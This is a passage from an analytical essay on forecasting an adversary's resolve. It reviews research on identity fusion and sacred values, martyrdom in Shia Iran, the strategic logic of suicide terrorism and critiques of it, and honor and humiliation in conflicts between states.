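Men who rated their own side's spirit higher relative to ISIS's were willing to make more sacrifices, with a correlation of 0.40. The correlation for physical strength was 0.20, which was too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of some 54 men. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the gap between the two correlations could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that spirit matters more than physical strength.

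Studies with larger samples provide better evidence. Among 311 Spaniards, the perceived gap with ISIS in spiritual formidability predicted willingness to sacrifice, but the perceived gap in physical formidability did not. *Spiritual over physical formidability determines willingness to fight and sacrifice through loyalty* extended the finding to people in the Middle East, Europe and North America. Among American military cadets, stronger loyalty to the group accounted for the link between spiritual formidability and willingness to sacrifice.

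In experiments, Gómez and Atran told some Spaniards that most of their compatriots considered ISIS's spiritual strength very high. These people became less willing to sacrifice for democracy and less supportive of armed intervention. Telling people that Spain's own spirit was strong or weak made no difference. A reputation for devotion may therefore frighten an adversary's opponents even if it is undeserved, which gives the adversary a reason to exaggerate its devotion.

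The paper presents the frontline results as a check on the view that fighters weigh costs and benefits. A game theorist could reply that fighters include spiritual strength in that calculation. In another of the team's studies, 1,164 people judged spiritual strength more important than physical strength for winning a battle. A fighter who agrees and thinks his side has more spiritual strength should expect to win, and in Pape's equation a higher chance of success, p(B), is a reason to hold out. The researchers cannot rule out this explanation because they did not vary the cost of fighting or the odds of victory.

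A survey of 650 Israeli settlers in the West Bank distinguishes better between the two explanations. As Atran describes it, the settlers considered the dismantling of their settlements under a peace deal and rated how effective and how morally right resistance would be. Their willingness to picket and block streets fitted a rational model, but their willingness to use violence depended only on whether they thought it was right. This is good evidence that some people disregard the chance of success when they say what they would do, though answering a survey carries no risk.

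### How many devoted actors there are

In his 2025 review, Atran gives the share of devoted actors in four populations.

| Place and year | Respondents | Fused with | Sacred value | Devoted actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco, 2014 | Residents of two city neighborhoods with a history of militant recruitment | A family-like group of friends | Strict Islamic law (Sharia) | About one-third |
| Gaza, 2025 | Representative sample after 15 months of war | Palestine | Sharia as the law of the land | About one-fifth |
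| Spain, 2014 | Large general sample | Spain | Democracy | 12% |
| Taiwan, 2025 | 613 reservists, first responders, community leaders, and transport and communications staff | Taiwan | Democracy | 49% |

In Morocco and Gaza, only people who were fused and also held the sacred value scored above the midpoint of the sacrifice scale, meaning they were more willing than unwilling to make sacrifices. Spanish devoted actors scored higher than other Spaniards only after a reminder of terrorism, and even then they scored below the midpoint.

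It would be a mistake to read the last column as a ranking. The Taiwanese held jobs that an invasion would draw them into, and the Moroccans lived in places that researchers had picked for their militant history. The group matters as well. Among the Peshmerga in Iraq, 95 percent were fused with a close circle of friends and 26 percent with the worldwide Muslim community, so a survey that asked about friends would find far more devoted actors than one that asked about the faith. (Atran's 2016 account of the Spanish research names a group of friends where the 2025 review names Spain.)

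The Taiwanese figure is also valuable because the team recorded it before any invasion, so it could one day serve as a real test. The Gaza survey came after more than a year of bombardment, so it cannot separate devotion that sustained the war from devotion that the war produced. Its respondents rated Palestinians much stronger spiritually than physically, and rated Israel, the United States and even Iran stronger physically than spiritually.

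### Six studies without an interaction

Martel and colleagues' six surveys on gun rights and abortion allow a more direct comparison. The surveys covered 1,272 people, all American except for one Spanish sample. The researchers used several questions each to measure sacred values, moral convictions and fusion, then asked how willing people were to fight or die for their position.

Fusion was the best predictor in all six studies, though in one it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. When the researchers controlled for fusion, sacred values significantly improved the prediction in only one study. In the equation above, b was positive, c was usually close to zero, and d, the interaction term, was indistinguishable from zero in every study.

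This appears to directly contradict the Spanish experiment. Rivalry does not explain the difference, since Ángel Gómez and Alexandra Vázquez worked on both papers. Sample size is also an unlikely explanation. The six samples ranged from 108 to 291 people, and a study of that size would often fail to detect an interaction as small as the one in Spain. But if an effect of that size had been present in all six studies, the chance of missing it in every one would have been about 1 percent, by a rough calculation.

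The devoted-actor hypothesis concerns fusion with a group, such as Spain or a band of comrades, whereas Martel and colleagues measured fusion with the cause itself, using statements such as "I am one with my position on gun control". A person who agrees with that already sees the value as part of themselves, so asking separately about the value adds less information. In later work, Atran's team used fusion with a value as a stand-in for a sacred value. By that convention, the six studies found that one kind of sacred value predicted sacrifice very well.

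The settings also differ. In Spain the combination stood out when people had just written about a terrorist attack by outsiders, whereas nobody reminded the gun and abortion respondents of an enemy. One of the six studies did threaten respondents personally, though not their group, by telling them that a panel of psychologists disagreed with how they saw themselves. Fusion then predicted sacrifice more strongly. Martel and colleagues suggest that sacred values may matter more in conflicts between groups, and that in Iraq they formed part of the fighters' battle cry.

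The results are compatible if fusion and sacred values strengthen each other's effects only when an outside group threatens the cause, but not if they do so for any cause at any time. Nobody has yet shown that the interaction depends on threat by taking both sets of measures from the same people, with and without one. Until someone does, a forecaster who can ask only a few questions should probably ask about fusion with the cause and treat any extra effect of the combination as unproven.

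### Fusion can fade

Researchers long described fusion as irrevocable. Bautista and colleagues tested this by repeating surveys through two national crises. In Spain, 22,826 people took part between 2017 and 2022. Their average fusion with the country was about 2.3 on the 0-to-6 scale before the pandemic, rose to 2.7 in 2020, and fell to 2.2 by 2022. In a separate experiment, Spaniards who wrote about the hardest months of the pandemic scored slightly higher on fusion than those who wrote about a trip to work or school.

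Fusion changed more in Ukraine. On the circle test, average fusion with the country was 0.71 shortly before Russia's 2022 invasion, 0.89 early in the invasion and 0.72 eight months later. Fusion with democracy also rose and fell. However, each wave questioned different people, and none of the samples was representative. Men made up 49 percent of the last sample, compared with 64 percent in the earlier waves, so some of the apparent fall may reflect a change in who answered the survey.

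If the pattern is real, punishment may raise V, the value of what the target is defending, steeply at first and less as the war goes on. A poll taken before the attack would then understate early resistance, and one taken in the first weeks would overstate later unity. But the last Ukrainian survey took place during a large Ukrainian counteroffensive, so a country can evidently fight hard even when average fusion has returned to its prewar level, perhaps because a committed minority, an army and a draft sustain the resistance that a surge of feeling started.

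Fusion may also last longer in such a minority than in the public. In a study of 35 Spanish prisons that Atran summarizes, jihadists reported being as fused with their group and their religion as when they were sentenced, on average almost five years earlier, while members of violent gangs reported a decline. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a national average can fall while fusion among the most dangerous people hardly changes.

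### From answers to actions

Most of this evidence consists of what people say they would do. The strongest link to behavior comes from the 2011 civil war in Libya, where Martel and colleagues report that fusion with one's battalion was associated with volunteering for the front line instead of logistical work, a choice that carried real risk. The causal direction is uncertain, since shared danger can itself produce fusion. Gómez and Atran point out that the Libyan study did not measure values. It therefore supports the importance of fusion but does not show whether a sacred cause adds anything.

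Brain imaging can't close this gap. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (Hamid, Pretus and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, and a related project scanned Moroccan immigrants in Spain who professed support for armed jihad. By Atran's account, participants were more willing to make sacrifices over sacred issues, such as caricatures of the Prophet, than over lesser ones, such as women refusing the veil. While they considered the sacred issues, brain areas associated with deliberation and weighing downsides were less active, and areas associated with rules and with subjective value were more active. This is evidence that people process the two kinds of issue differently, and don't just talk about them differently. Researchers can't tell from the scans what a person is thinking, because each brain area takes part in many tasks, and they can't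 tell who would actually fight. The activity in areas linked to subjective value is even consistent with a rational-choice reading, in which the sacred option simply has a very high value.

The step from individuals to governments is harder still. Atran says that the framework does not directly model elite decisions and treats leadership mainly as a condition that helps make followers devoted. As a partial link between the two, he reports that over two decades of Palestinian polling, Hamas tended to turn to violence after public support for it had risen. This lag would help a forecaster, but it comes from one organization, and a politician acting on calculation rather than devotion would also wait for public support.

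Whether a country keeps fighting can depend on a few leaders, as it did in Britain in May 1940. Atran attributes Britain's refusal to negotiate with Hitler to the nation's devotion to its values, and contrasts Britain with France. But he also notes that Lord Halifax, a member of the government, favored negotiations, and that Churchill discussed the possibility in the War Cabinet on 27 May before firmly rejecting it. Both men had the same public behind them, so a German forecaster with a perfect survey of British fusion could have estimated how hard the country would fight if the cabinet refused terms, but not whether the cabinet would refuse.

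## Martyrdom: belief, organization and calculation

Martyrdom involves more than a person's readiness to die, which Atran and his colleagues try to measure with surveys. Most people who would die for a cause never get the chance. An organization has to find them, train them and choose a target, and its reasons may be very different from theirs. Afterwards, a community has to accept the death as martyrdom rather than a waste, a crime or a suicide. That judgment doesn't always depend on how willing the person was, and a community may honor a reluctant conscript while ignoring a willing attacker.

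*Martyrdom and the Struggle for Power* (Gölz, 2019) treats "martyr" as a title that a community gives to the dead, who cannot control whether they receive it. A person called a martyr may have acted out of despair, duty to family, religious obligation or hope of paradise, and the title is not enough to tell which. A forecaster who counts martyrs' posters therefore learns mainly about the people who put them up.

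Gölz also argues that martyrdom suits the weaker side in a conflict. Dying for a position that nobody threatens looks senseless, so a martyrdom story needs a stronger and unjust enemy, and a victim who could and should have lived. A community can then retell a defeat as a moral victory. Religion helps but isn't essential, since the mostly secular Palestine Liberation Organization made martyrdom a routine part of its rhetoric in the 1970s. In *Kerbalaparadigma*, Gölz adds that audiences take more easily to a hero who acts from weakness than to one who acts from strength. An attacker who uses overwhelming force therefore provides the stronger enemy that the story needs.

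### Karbala and the death of a leader

Shia Islam has a story of martyrdom at its center. In 680 Husayn ibn Ali, the Prophet Muhammad's grandson, refused the caliph Yazid's demand for allegiance. People in the Iraqi city of Kufa wrote to Husayn promising to support him against Yazid, and he set out to join them with about 72 men. Yazid's troops stopped him on the way and forced him to camp at Karbala, where an army of at least 4,000 faced his party. The Kufans did not rescue him, and on 10 October the army killed Husayn and nearly all his men.

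Shia Muslims mourn Husayn every year on Ashura, the anniversary of his death. According to The Sunday Times' *Martyrdom and the Iranian state*, the story of his death strengthened Shia piety more than Shia political power for centuries. It consoled people who had no power, and it first helped to found a state in the Iranian revolution of 1979. *Political Martyrdom Revisited* (Didyk, 2023) describes the thinkers who prepared this change. One was Ali Shariati, who taught that the highest martyr enters a battle to expose injustice, knowing he will die.

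Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, called the Shah "the Yazid of our time", and his government gave Saddam Hussein the same role during the war of 1980 to 1988, according to The New World's *Trump is walking into a holy war*. *‘Āshurā Paradigm in Iran-Iraq War Poetry* describes how Iranians traced the authority of Iraq's rulers back to Yazid, while Iran's leaders ignored the fact that most Iraqis were Shia. Because the story fits so many enemies, a forecaster can't learn much from it about how Iran will treat a particular one.

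The killing of a leader fits the story of Karbala better than most events in a war. It provides a named victim and a stronger enemy to blame. It also puts his followers in the position of the Kufans, who promised Husayn help and did not send it. Some Kufans were so ashamed that they marched against Yazid's dynasty a few years later, and most of them died. By custom, mourners gather again forty days after a death, so a forecaster can mark the date in advance. After the Shah's forces killed protesters in Qom in January 1978, crowds in other cities marked the fortieth day, the security forces killed some of them, and forty days later the mourning began again.

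According to Alontsev and Smagin's *Every Day Is Ashura?* (2022), a cult of "new martyrs" developed within the older one after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and the Iraqi militia leader Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis in 2020. State television used the same language for Ali Khamenei in March 2026, announcing that he had drunk the "draft of martyrdom" (The Spectator, 2026). But Alontsev and Smagin also find that the state's control over the symbols has made them routine. People who have heard the call to Karbala for forty years do not necessarily respond each time.

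The state also runs martyrdom as an institution. The Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans Affairs has supported the families of the war dead, and the government has given many relatives scholarships. This support eases the hardship a death causes the family. It does much less to offset the government's loss, since the government pays for the support and still loses a soldier.

Iranians also disagree with the state about who counts as a martyr. After the protests of 2022, Didyk surveyed 386 Iranians at home and abroad. Of the respondents, 82 percent considered the dead of the war with Iraq martyrs, but 77 percent would exclude those who died for the revolution, a group in which officials include Soleimani. Families of protesters killed in 2022 have put the word "martyr" on the tombstones. The respondents came from private social media groups, and only 37 percent were Shia, compared with about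 90 percent of people in Iran, so the sample does not represent the country. The results do suggest asking, when a leader dies, whether people see him as a defender of the country or of the regime.

### Suicide attack as strategy

Political scientists who study suicide attacks have mostly shifted their focus from individual bombers to the organizations behind them. Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, counted 188 attacks between 1980 and 2001 in which the attackers killed themselves. Of these, 179 were part of organized campaigns, and nearly all the campaigns had the stated aim of removing a state's forces from land the group regarded as its own. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka carried out 75 attacks, more than any other group. Their ideology was partly Marxist, and their recruits came from a mostly Hindu population.

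Pape treats these attacks as coercion by the weaker side. A group that cannot conquer territory can still punish, so the inequality p × C > V applies with the government as the target. Suicide attacks raise C, the harm, because they killed an average of 13 people each, compared with fewer than one for the average terrorist incident (both figures exclude September 11). They also raise p, the expected chance of further harm, because threats of retaliation do little to deter people who intend to die. Groups raise p further through rituals, public honor and payments to families, which Pape calls the "art of martyrdom" and which make it believable that more volunteers will come.

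Pape's best evidence concerns when groups stop attacking. In 1995 Hamas held back while Israel and the PLO negotiated an Israeli withdrawal from West Bank towns, attacked when it thought Israel was stalling, and stopped after Israel moved faster. Mahmud al-Zahar, a Hamas leader, said, "We must calculate the benefit and cost of continued armed operations." Six of the 11 campaigns that had ended by 2001 were followed by some concession, ranging from talks to a complete withdrawal, and the other five changed nothing. Pape expected more ambitious campaigns to fail because bombers cannot do enough damage to make a state give up something vital.

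One campaign fits this account badly. Pape writes that irrational attacks would follow provocations and have little to do with negotiations, yet he lists the purpose of four Hamas attacks that killed 58 people in early 1996 as retaliation for an Israeli assassination. An organization that acts on calculation can evidently take revenge a few months later, or calculate that its supporters want revenge.

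The most damaging criticism concerns his choice of cases. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008), in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, point out that Pape collected only suicide attacks. His data show how often a suicide attack had to do with an occupation: 178 times out of 188. A government thinking of sending troops abroad needs to know the reverse, which is how much an occupation raises the chance that attackers will use suicide tactics:

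P(suicide | occupation) − P(suicide | no occupation)

Here P(suicide | occupation) is the share of occupation-related terrorist attacks that are suicide attacks, and the other term is the same share for all other attacks. Pape counts 4,155 terrorist attacks for the period, which leaves 3,967 that did not involve suicide, and nobody recorded how many of those were occupation-related. If all of them were, suicide attacks make up 178 of 4,145 occupation-related attacks, or 4 percent, and all 10 of the other attacks, so the difference is about −0.96. If none of them were, suicide attacks make up all 178 occupation-related attacks and only 10 of the other 3,977, so the difference is almost +1. (Ashworth and colleagues give 0.944 as the upper limit, but their own counts yield 0.997.) The data therefore cannot show whether occupation makes suicide attacks more or less likely.

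The same problem affects the argument about religion. The Tamil Tigers show that a largely secular group can use suicide attacks on a large scale, but religious groups could still be more inclined to use them. If religious extremist groups were rare and every one of them used suicide attacks, secular groups could still account for most of the attacks in the data.

Pape also gives belief a large role. He allows that many bombers may be fanatical even if the leaders who send them are not, and he holds that the art of martyrdom works better the more closely it matches what the community already believes. He did not count attacks that a state ordered, such as Iran's human-wave assaults in the war with Iraq, so his findings are a poor guide to how a government will behave.

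### Free riders and informers

Any group that sends people to die has to worry about members who might betray it. Iannaccone and Berman's *Religious extremism* explains why strict religious groups handle this risk well, starting with peaceful sects. A sect that runs schools and clinics and helps members in trouble will attract free riders, people who take the benefits and contribute little. Burdensome demands keep them out, which is the core of what economists call the club model. Suppose membership is worth 10 to anyone who joins, and the rules on dress, diet and outside friendships impose a burden of 12 on a man with a good job and 6 on a man with poor prospects. Only the man with poor prospects joins. The rules also make life outside the group harder, so members put more time into the group.

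*Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (Berman and Laitin, 2008) extends the model to violence. The more valuable the target, the more an enemy will pay an informer. If the reward for betrayal is worth 30, a member whose family gets services worth 10 may inform, while one whose family gets services worth 40 probably won't. Groups with large welfare networks should therefore be deadlier. Hamas and Hezbollah, which have such networks, were more lethal than Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which has a similar theology but no network. Berman and Laitin also find that groups choose suicide attacks against well-defended targets. One reason is that a dead attacker cannot reveal the rest of the cell under interrogation.

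On this view, doctrine usually changes to fit behavior. The Palestinian Muslim Brotherhood, from which Hamas grew, opposed violence against Israel for decades. According to Iannaccone and Berman, it changed course during the first Palestinian uprising, when secular nationalists threatened its popular support. They add that religious militants are generally good at reinterpreting their sacred texts to suit a new policy. If this view is right, an analyst who wants early warning would learn more from watching a group's rivals and clinics than from studying its sermons.

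The evidence for this is thinner than the theory. Three organizations make a small sample, and they differ in more than their welfare work; Hezbollah, for example, has had Iranian money to build its schools and clinics. And because the comparison uses groups with similar theologies, it can show that theology is not enough to make a group deadly, but not that theology makes no difference. The Tamil Tigers, nominally atheists, are an awkward case for a theory of religious clubs, and Berman and Laitin accept that Sri Lanka and Iraq may not conform precisely to their model. (The Tigers did make extreme demands of their members, who carried cyanide capsules in case of capture, so perhaps a club needs sacrifice more than it needs God.)

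Belief also helps explain the bomber's own decision, since he will not live to use services such as a clinic. For the choice to be rational, he has to care enough about his family's future, his reputation, the cause or an afterlife to give up everything else. Berman and Laitin cite interviews by the psychologist Ariel Merari with failed Palestinian attackers and with attackers' families. All the attackers were psychologically healthy, and none gave religion or paradise as the main motive. This is evidence against the cruder theological explanations, though men who failed may differ from men who carried out their attacks.

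### Who the attackers were

The available biographies don't support the older explanation that poverty leads people to martyrdom because those with nothing to lose have less reason to stay alive. Researchers compared 129 Hezbollah members who died fighting between 1982 and 1994, and whose life stories appeared in the group's newspaper, with other Lebanese of similar age. About 28 percent of the fighters were poor, compared with 33 percent of the population, and 47 percent had reached at least secondary school, compared with 38 percent. But the stories gave enough detail to judge poverty in only 50 cases, and just three of the 129 died in suicide attacks.

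*Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism*, by Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, examines 157 Palestinians who carried out or attempted suicide attacks between 2000 and 2006. About 20 percent had a degree or were studying for one, compared with 8 percent of Palestinians overall. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since the attackers were 21 years old on average, an age at which many people are students.

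These profiles cannot show who volunteered, because organizations choose among volunteers. If 1,000 poor men and 50 students volunteer for 20 missions and the commander prefers students, all 20 bombers may be students. Benmelech and colleagues found a pattern that suggests such selection. When unemployment was high, attackers were older, better educated and more experienced, and they struck more important targets. Hard times may thus improve the quality of attacks without increasing their number. A forecaster can use this evidence to reject the idea that desperation explains most suicide attacks, but it does not measure belief, and the forecaster should be wary of inferring a whole population's devotion from the small group that recruiters picked.

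### Creeds of sacrifice that gave way

Organizations that send bombers can stop when it suits them. Governments that preach sacrifice to millions have done so too, though sometimes very late.

By the summer of 1982 Iran had recovered most of the territory that Iraq had seized. Khomeini then invaded Iraq and fought for six more years, invoking Karbala. A forecaster who ignored devotion might well have expected peace in 1982. But relying on devotion would have led to the wrong forecast for July 1988, when Khomeini accepted a United Nations ceasefire and compared the decision to drinking poison. According to The New World, he called those who had died as martyrs happy and added, "Unhappy am I that I still survive".

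By then Iraq had retaken the Faw peninsula, Iraqi missiles had hit Tehran, the American navy had sunk Iranian ships, and volunteers for the front had become scarce. In a letter that became public in 2006, Khomeini cited his military commander's view that Iran could not expect victory for another five years and would need thousands more tanks and hundreds of aircraft to win. In the terms of *Bombing to Win*, p(B), the chance of securing the benefit, had collapsed. Khomeini's language hardly changed when his policy did. He still spoke of martyrdom, which he had used to send men to the front, when he mourned having to stop.

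Japan is the harder test because its soldiers had shown extraordinary devotion. On the Aleutian island of Attu in 1943, all but about 30 of some 2,400 defenders died. More than 3,000 pilots died in suicide missions in the last year of the war, and officials used slogans about a hundred million people dying together rather than surrendering. American planners had reason to expect extreme resistance to an invasion.

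Between 6 and 9 August 1945, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan and the Soviet Union entered the war against it. Japan's six-man war council still split three to three. All six wanted to preserve the throne, but they disagreed over whether to insist on further terms about occupation, disarmament and war crimes trials. Emperor Hirohito sided with the three whose only condition was preserving the throne. Officers tried to stop the surrender by seizing the palace but failed, and within weeks millions of armed men had laid down their weapons because the emperor told them to.

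Historians still argue over whether the bombs, the Soviet attack or the blockade mattered most in Japan's surrender, and Pape's study of air campaigns attributes it mainly to Japan's inability to defend its home islands. For a forecaster, the emperor's authority matters just as much. Because people were expected to die for him, he could also order them to stop fighting. Khomeini had similar authority in Iran. Both men also kept what they held most sacred, the throne for the emperor and the Islamic Republic for Khomeini. A model that treats devotion as a fixed trait of a nation leaves out the role of such a leader. Forecasters would have done better to ask who could end the fighting without seeming to betray the cause, and what that person would insist on keeping.

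In August 2006 the historian Bernard Lewis warned in The Wall Street Journal that Iran's leaders might consider 22 August a fitting date for an apocalyptic attack on Israel. Iran had promised to answer an international offer on its nuclear program by that date. Lewis noted that it corresponded to the night in the Islamic calendar when many Muslims commemorate Muhammad's journey to Jerusalem and heaven. He said an attack was far from certain, but argued that people with apocalyptic beliefs would not fear nuclear retaliation and might even welcome it.

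On 22 August Iran gave foreign diplomats a written reply that offered talks but not a halt to enrichment. The date also had an ordinary explanation, since it was the last day of Mordad, a month in Iran's civil calendar. One quiet day does little to refute a warning of low probability. A forecaster who had put the chance at 5 percent would have an excellent Brier score of 0.0025 for the day, while one who had said 50 percent would score 0.25. Lewis gave no number, so nobody can score his warning. The anniversary has since passed about twenty times without such an attack, which is stronger evidence against the theory than the first date was.

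These cases don't show how often a fight to the end occurs, because people remember them for ending in retreat or anticlimax. In Germany in 1945, Hitler fought on until Soviet troops were close to his bunker, and his successors surrendered about a week after his suicide. A forecaster therefore shouldn't put the chance of a fight to the end at zero. The decision seems to rest with a few people at the top, as in Britain in 1940.

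### What martyrdom rhetoric is worth to a forecaster

Rhetoric that appears whatever a government is about to do carries little information. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a government will refuse terms. Its leaders talk of martyrdom in 95 percent of the cases where they go on to refuse, and in 90 percent of those where they go on to accept, as Khomeini did. Hearing such talk then raises the probability of refusal only from 0.30 to 0.31:

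(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31

A sign that takes effort or sacrifice to produce can be more informative. If volunteers rush to the front in 60 percent of the cases that end in refusal and in 20 percent of those that end in acceptance, observing such a rush raises the probability of refusal from 0.30 to 0.56. These percentages are invented, but an analyst could estimate real ones from past crises. A change in language may also be informative. If a government that has always promised victory starts to praise noble defeat, it may be preparing its public for a last stand or for a ceasefire.

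Martyrdom rhetoric is a better guide to smaller matters than to surrender. It shows which deaths a movement will use for recruitment, when crowds are likely to gather, and which concessions leaders would struggle to explain. It may also indicate how much suffering leaders can ask of their followers. Manara Magazine takes roughly this position, arguing that ideas of martyrdom need not make Iran's leaders irrational but can change the losses they are prepared to accept. This implies that leaders will retreat later, and after greater losses, than a simple model would predict, which fits both Iran in 1988 and Japan in 1945.

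The claim that a whole state is suicidal implies that no threat will ever deter it. A 2026 column in The Jerusalem Post comes close to this claim when it describes hardliners within Iran's regime. It argues that they can treat survival as proof of God's favor and defeat as martyrdom, so pressure may strengthen them either way, and it warns that unfinished confrontations with such regimes are dangerous. Some of Iran's hardliners may well think like this. But if both winning and losing confirm the theory, no outcome can count against it, and the forecast leaves out Iran's record of retreats.

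The error matters because deterrence is the main alternative to preventive war. Suppose a nuclear attack would do a country 1,000 units of harm, while a preventive war would do it 50 and be certain to remove the danger. War then looks worthwhile once the chance of an unprovoked attack exceeds 5 percent. An analyst who estimates that chance at 1 percent will advise waiting, and one who estimates it at 10 percent will advise war. No state has ever launched a nuclear attack expecting its own destruction, so neither estimate can be checked against past cases, and a vivid speech about martyrdom can easily account for the difference between them. The calculation also assumes that the war works. If the war kills leaders whose followers then mourn them as new Husayns, and leaves the survivors more determined to get a bomb, the country has suffered the 50 units of harm and still faces the risk.

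## Honor, humiliation and revenge

After an American drone killed General Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran's leaders promised revenge. Five days later they fired ballistic missiles at an American base, after telling Iraq's government that the attack was coming. The warning makes more sense if Iran's aim was to restore its honor rather than to kill.

Honor is a person's standing in their own eyes and in the eyes of others. An insult damages it, and a fitting response restores it. Pitt-Rivers, in *The code of Honour*, describes it as a feeling, the conduct that shows the feeling, and other people's judgment of that conduct. Honor resembles a sacred value because money can rarely restore it, but a fitting act can settle a matter of honor, whereas someone who holds land sacred will still refuse to sell it next year.

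Honor also resembles a reputation for resolve, which *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) defines as a reputation for being unlikely to back down in a certain class of disputes. In its purely strategic form, such a reputation matters only because it makes later opponents concede sooner. A government that expected no later opponents would do nothing to protect it, but might still defend its honor. Revenge is simpler than either, since the avenger wants the offender to suffer whether or not anyone else sees it.

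Humiliation is a loss of standing, and it hurts most when everyone knows that everyone else saw it. The historian Wyatt-Brown treats humiliation as what drives people to seek vindication. A state has no feelings, but in E-International Relations' *Why Nations Fight*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that people project their own need for esteem onto their country and feel better when it wins.

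### Insults, apologies and a 21-gun salute

In *Honor, Symbols, and War*, O'Neill uses game theory to study insults, prestige and apologies between states. One of his models concerns "face", the deference people expect others to show someone. One party imposes on another, who resists or defers, and onlookers revise their expectations of both. An insult can therefore work as a challenge, because letting it pass makes further insults more likely.

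O'Neill collected 121 incidents for the chapter *Apologies* from news reports between 1980 and 1995. In each, someone made, demanded or refused an apology in a matter between states. Governments apologized for stray overflights and for American marines carrying Canada's flag upside down, but seldom for cutting aid or raising tariffs, which may do more damage. An adversary model that ranks injuries by material damage will therefore misjudge which ones require a response.

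Apologies between states work even when they are plainly insincere. Governments negotiate them and sometimes coerce them, and the recipient declares the matter closed without forgiving anyone. O'Neill argues that such apologies are addressed mainly to the rest of the world and restore the injured side's face.

The form of an apology can matter more than its words. In 1914 Mexican soldiers briefly detained several American sailors at Tampico. President Huerta was ready to apologize verbally, but the United States also demanded a 21-gun salute to its flag. He refused, although the salute would have had almost no material cost for Mexico. The dispute led to a battle that killed several hundred people and to the American occupation of Veracruz.

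O'Neill sketches a model in which a person of honor suffers a penalty for failing to apologize when an apology is due, or for apologizing when it is not. The penalty grows with the person's honor. If an undeserved apology would bring a practical gain of 50, someone who would lose 20 in honor would apologize, but someone who would lose 80 would not. In 1980, while Americans were being held hostage in Tehran, Iran demanded that Washington apologize for its involvement with the shah, and President Carter refused on the grounds of America's "honor and integrity".

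### An insult in a hallway

The best-known experiments on insults took place at the University of Michigan. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, by Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, compared white male students from the American South with students from the North. The researchers believed that men in the South still learn to answer insults. In each of three experiments, an actor bumped some of the students in a narrow hallway and called each of them an "asshole", while other students walked past without incident.

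The first experiment had 83 student participants. Observers rated 65 percent of insulted northerners as more amused than angry, compared with 15 percent of insulted southerners. The students then completed a story in which a man makes passes at another man's fiancée. Among southerners, 75 percent of those insulted ended the story with violence or a threat of it, compared with 20 percent of those not insulted. Among northerners, 41 percent of those insulted did so, compared with 55 percent of those not insulted.

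In the second experiment, with 173 students, the researchers measured hormones in saliva. Cortisol, which rises with stress, went up 79 percent in insulted southerners and 42 percent in southerners who were not insulted. It went up 33 percent in insulted northerners and 39 percent in northerners who were not insulted. Testosterone rose 12 percent in insulted southerners and 4 to 6 percent in the other groups.

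The third experiment, with 148 students, came closest to testing behavior. Some of the students were insulted, and then a man of 6 feet 3 inches and 250 pounds walked straight at each student down a hallway with room for only one of them. On average, southerners who had not been insulted gave way when he was 108 inches away, and insulted southerners when he was 37 inches away. The insult made little difference to northerners.

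Other measures showed no such pattern. Insulted southerners did not see more hostility in photographs of faces or in ambiguous stories, and did not volunteer for stronger electric shocks. Emotion ratings in the later experiments gave weak and inconsistent results. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the insult mattered only where masculine honor was at stake, but they developed that explanation partly after seeing the results.

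Their main statistical test also favored the theory, because it compared insulted southerners with the average of the other three groups. For the theory to hold, the insult must affect southerners more than northerners. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the hallway result would pass a direct test of that difference, but neither hormone result would.

Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019), a critique of how a textbook by Nisbett and others presents the work, reports no known attempt to repeat the experiments and says that only the hallway game produced a clear statistical result. Studies of related questions offer some support. *The role of honour in interpersonal, intrapersonal and intergroup processes*, a review, cites work that links threats to honor with aggression among Turkish and Dutch-Turkish participants. In *The Good News about Honor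 Culture* (2013), an experiment with 82 people, those from honor cultures handled a conflict more constructively than others as long as nobody insulted them. Southerners in the hallway experiment were also courteous when they had not been insulted. If this carries over to governments, an adversary's record of accommodation may be a poor guide to its behavior after an insult.

### Presidents from the South

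One way to study honor in foreign policy is to compare presidents by upbringing, because nobody chooses an upbringing with a particular crisis in mind. About a third of American presidents grew up in the South. *Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) compared international disputes under these presidents with disputes under the others. Disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times more likely to end in an American victory.

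Dafoe and Caughey had derived these predictions from a formal model of leaders who care about their reputation for resolve. Suppose one president would lose 20 units of utility by backing down and another would lose 60. The second will accept more fighting to avoid backing down, so his disputes will last longer and his opponents will give up more often. Concern for honor or reputation can therefore be an advantage, which writers tend to miss when they treat it as a weakness of the other side.

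The researchers matched similar disputes and used permutation tests, which check how often randomly reshuffling the "Southern" label would produce a pattern as strong as the one observed. Other features of Southern presidencies did not seem to explain the results. However, Chicago Policy Review's *Lyndon B. Johnson and John F. Kennedy* points out that only 11 Southerners have held the office, so a few unusual presidencies could account for much of the pattern. The study is decent evidence that a leader's background can shift a forecast before a crisis starts, but it cannot show whether Southern presidents wanted to impress later opponents or could not bear to back down.

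### Al-Asad and Al Udeid

Iran's choices after Soleimani's death show how different motives lead to different forecasts. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an American reprisal would mean a loss of 100 for Iran. The probability of a reprisal is 0.2 after a deniable militia attack that kills a few Americans, 0.1 after an open strike that follows a warning and kills nobody, and 0.8 after a surprise strike that kills many. A model of pure loss avoidance includes only the expected losses from a reprisal. A pure revenge model adds a gain for harm done, which is 30 for the militia attack and 120 for the surprise strike. An honor model instead adds 30 for any strike that Iran carries out openly.

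| Iran's option | Cost model | Revenge model | Honor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Deniable militia attack | −20 | 10 | −20 |
| Open strike after a warning | −10 | −10 | **20** |
| Surprise strike with many deaths | −80 | **40** | −50 |

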